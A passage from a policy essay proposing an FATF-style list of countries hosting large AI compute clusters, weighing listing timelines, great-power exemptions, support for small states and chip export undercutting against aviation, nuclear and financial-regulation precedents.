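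The FATF put Monaco on its grey list 18 months after the country's evaluation and removed it 28 months later. A cluster of 3,200 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 90 days. On Monaco's timeline, an operator could finish six such runs in a row between a bad evaluation and the listing, and about fifteen between the evaluation and the country's removal from the list. It could finish 24 between two evaluations six years apart.

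Some of this delay is justified, because a government needs more than a month to write laws and train inspectors. But the FATF's one-year observation period makes less sense for a host that could double its computing capacity in that time. Assessors could visit the largest hosts every two years and return early if capacity doubled or a serious incident occurred.

A country list would work too slowly to stop a training run. Governments also need measures against a single tenant or site, just as port inspectors can detain a single ship. Aviation uses both kinds of measure. After an airliner that had taken off from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh crashed in October 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport within days. After such a decision, ICAO may investigate and propose improvements. Similarly, Arvenia's agency could cut off a suspicious tenant in an afternoon, while the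 list would address the reasons the agency had not noticed the tenant sooner.

### Countries that would never be listed

The United States and China host most of the world's advanced AI clusters. Neither would accept being listed, and an organization that needed their support would be unlikely to list them. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests in AI diverge. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade the United States and China to join, but would also help them protect themselves from being listed.

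The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect precedent because it treats countries unequally. IAEA inspections verify what countries without nuclear weapons declare, while the countries with the weapons accepted few limits. A list of AI hosts could rest on a similar bargain, because the United States and China both have an interest in keeping smaller groups from training dangerous models in badly supervised places. Malaysia could then fairly ask why its 12 largest sites deserved more scrutiny than hundreds in Virginia and Inner Mongolia.

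This objection is serious, but it doesn't make the list useless. The American and Chinese governments can regulate their own firms at home, whether or not they choose to. The list is meant for places where the firm's government has no inspectors and the host has little interest in sending any. The list would be much more credible if the United States published an assessment of its own sites by the same standard, even if it faced no penalty.

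The export side also depends on Washington. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument by Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI regulation. He argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. If he is right, a list would work only as long as it suited American policy. The EU could impose its own penalty by demanding extra evidence about models trained in listed countries, but this would not affect a tenant that sold nothing in Europe.

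### Small states and other suppliers

The FATF's listings fall heavily on poor countries, which have less say in its rules. According to U4, these countries can take part through regional bodies, observer seats and public consultations, but the FATF's members adopt the standards. If a few major AI powers started a list on their own, most of the countries on it would not have helped write its standard. Trager and colleagues propose reserving some board seats for countries without advanced AI industries, which is a sensible minimum.

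A list of AI hosts could spare most poor countries by ignoring those with no large sites. This is another advantage over certification, which would require even a country with no data centers to obtain a certificate before its AI products could enter member markets. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a small country that does have large sites could let the IAIO monitor them on its behalf while keeping the power to impose penalties. Kyrgyzstan received similar help after ICAO audited it in 2016. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials, and three other countries donated courses. Operators could pay for the IAIO's monitoring through a fee on each site.

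A listed host might also buy its chips from China instead of meeting the standard. Members of some export control agreements promise not to sell what another member has refused to sell, a policy known as "no undercut." A similar promise for chips would solve this problem only if China joined, and China has little reason to turn away a customer to support a list run by its rivals.

The risk is smaller if a first listing brings extra checks instead of a ban, because Arvenia could keep buying Nvidia chips while it hired inspectors. Bans should be rare, and governments should expect them to slow a determined host rather than make it cooperate.
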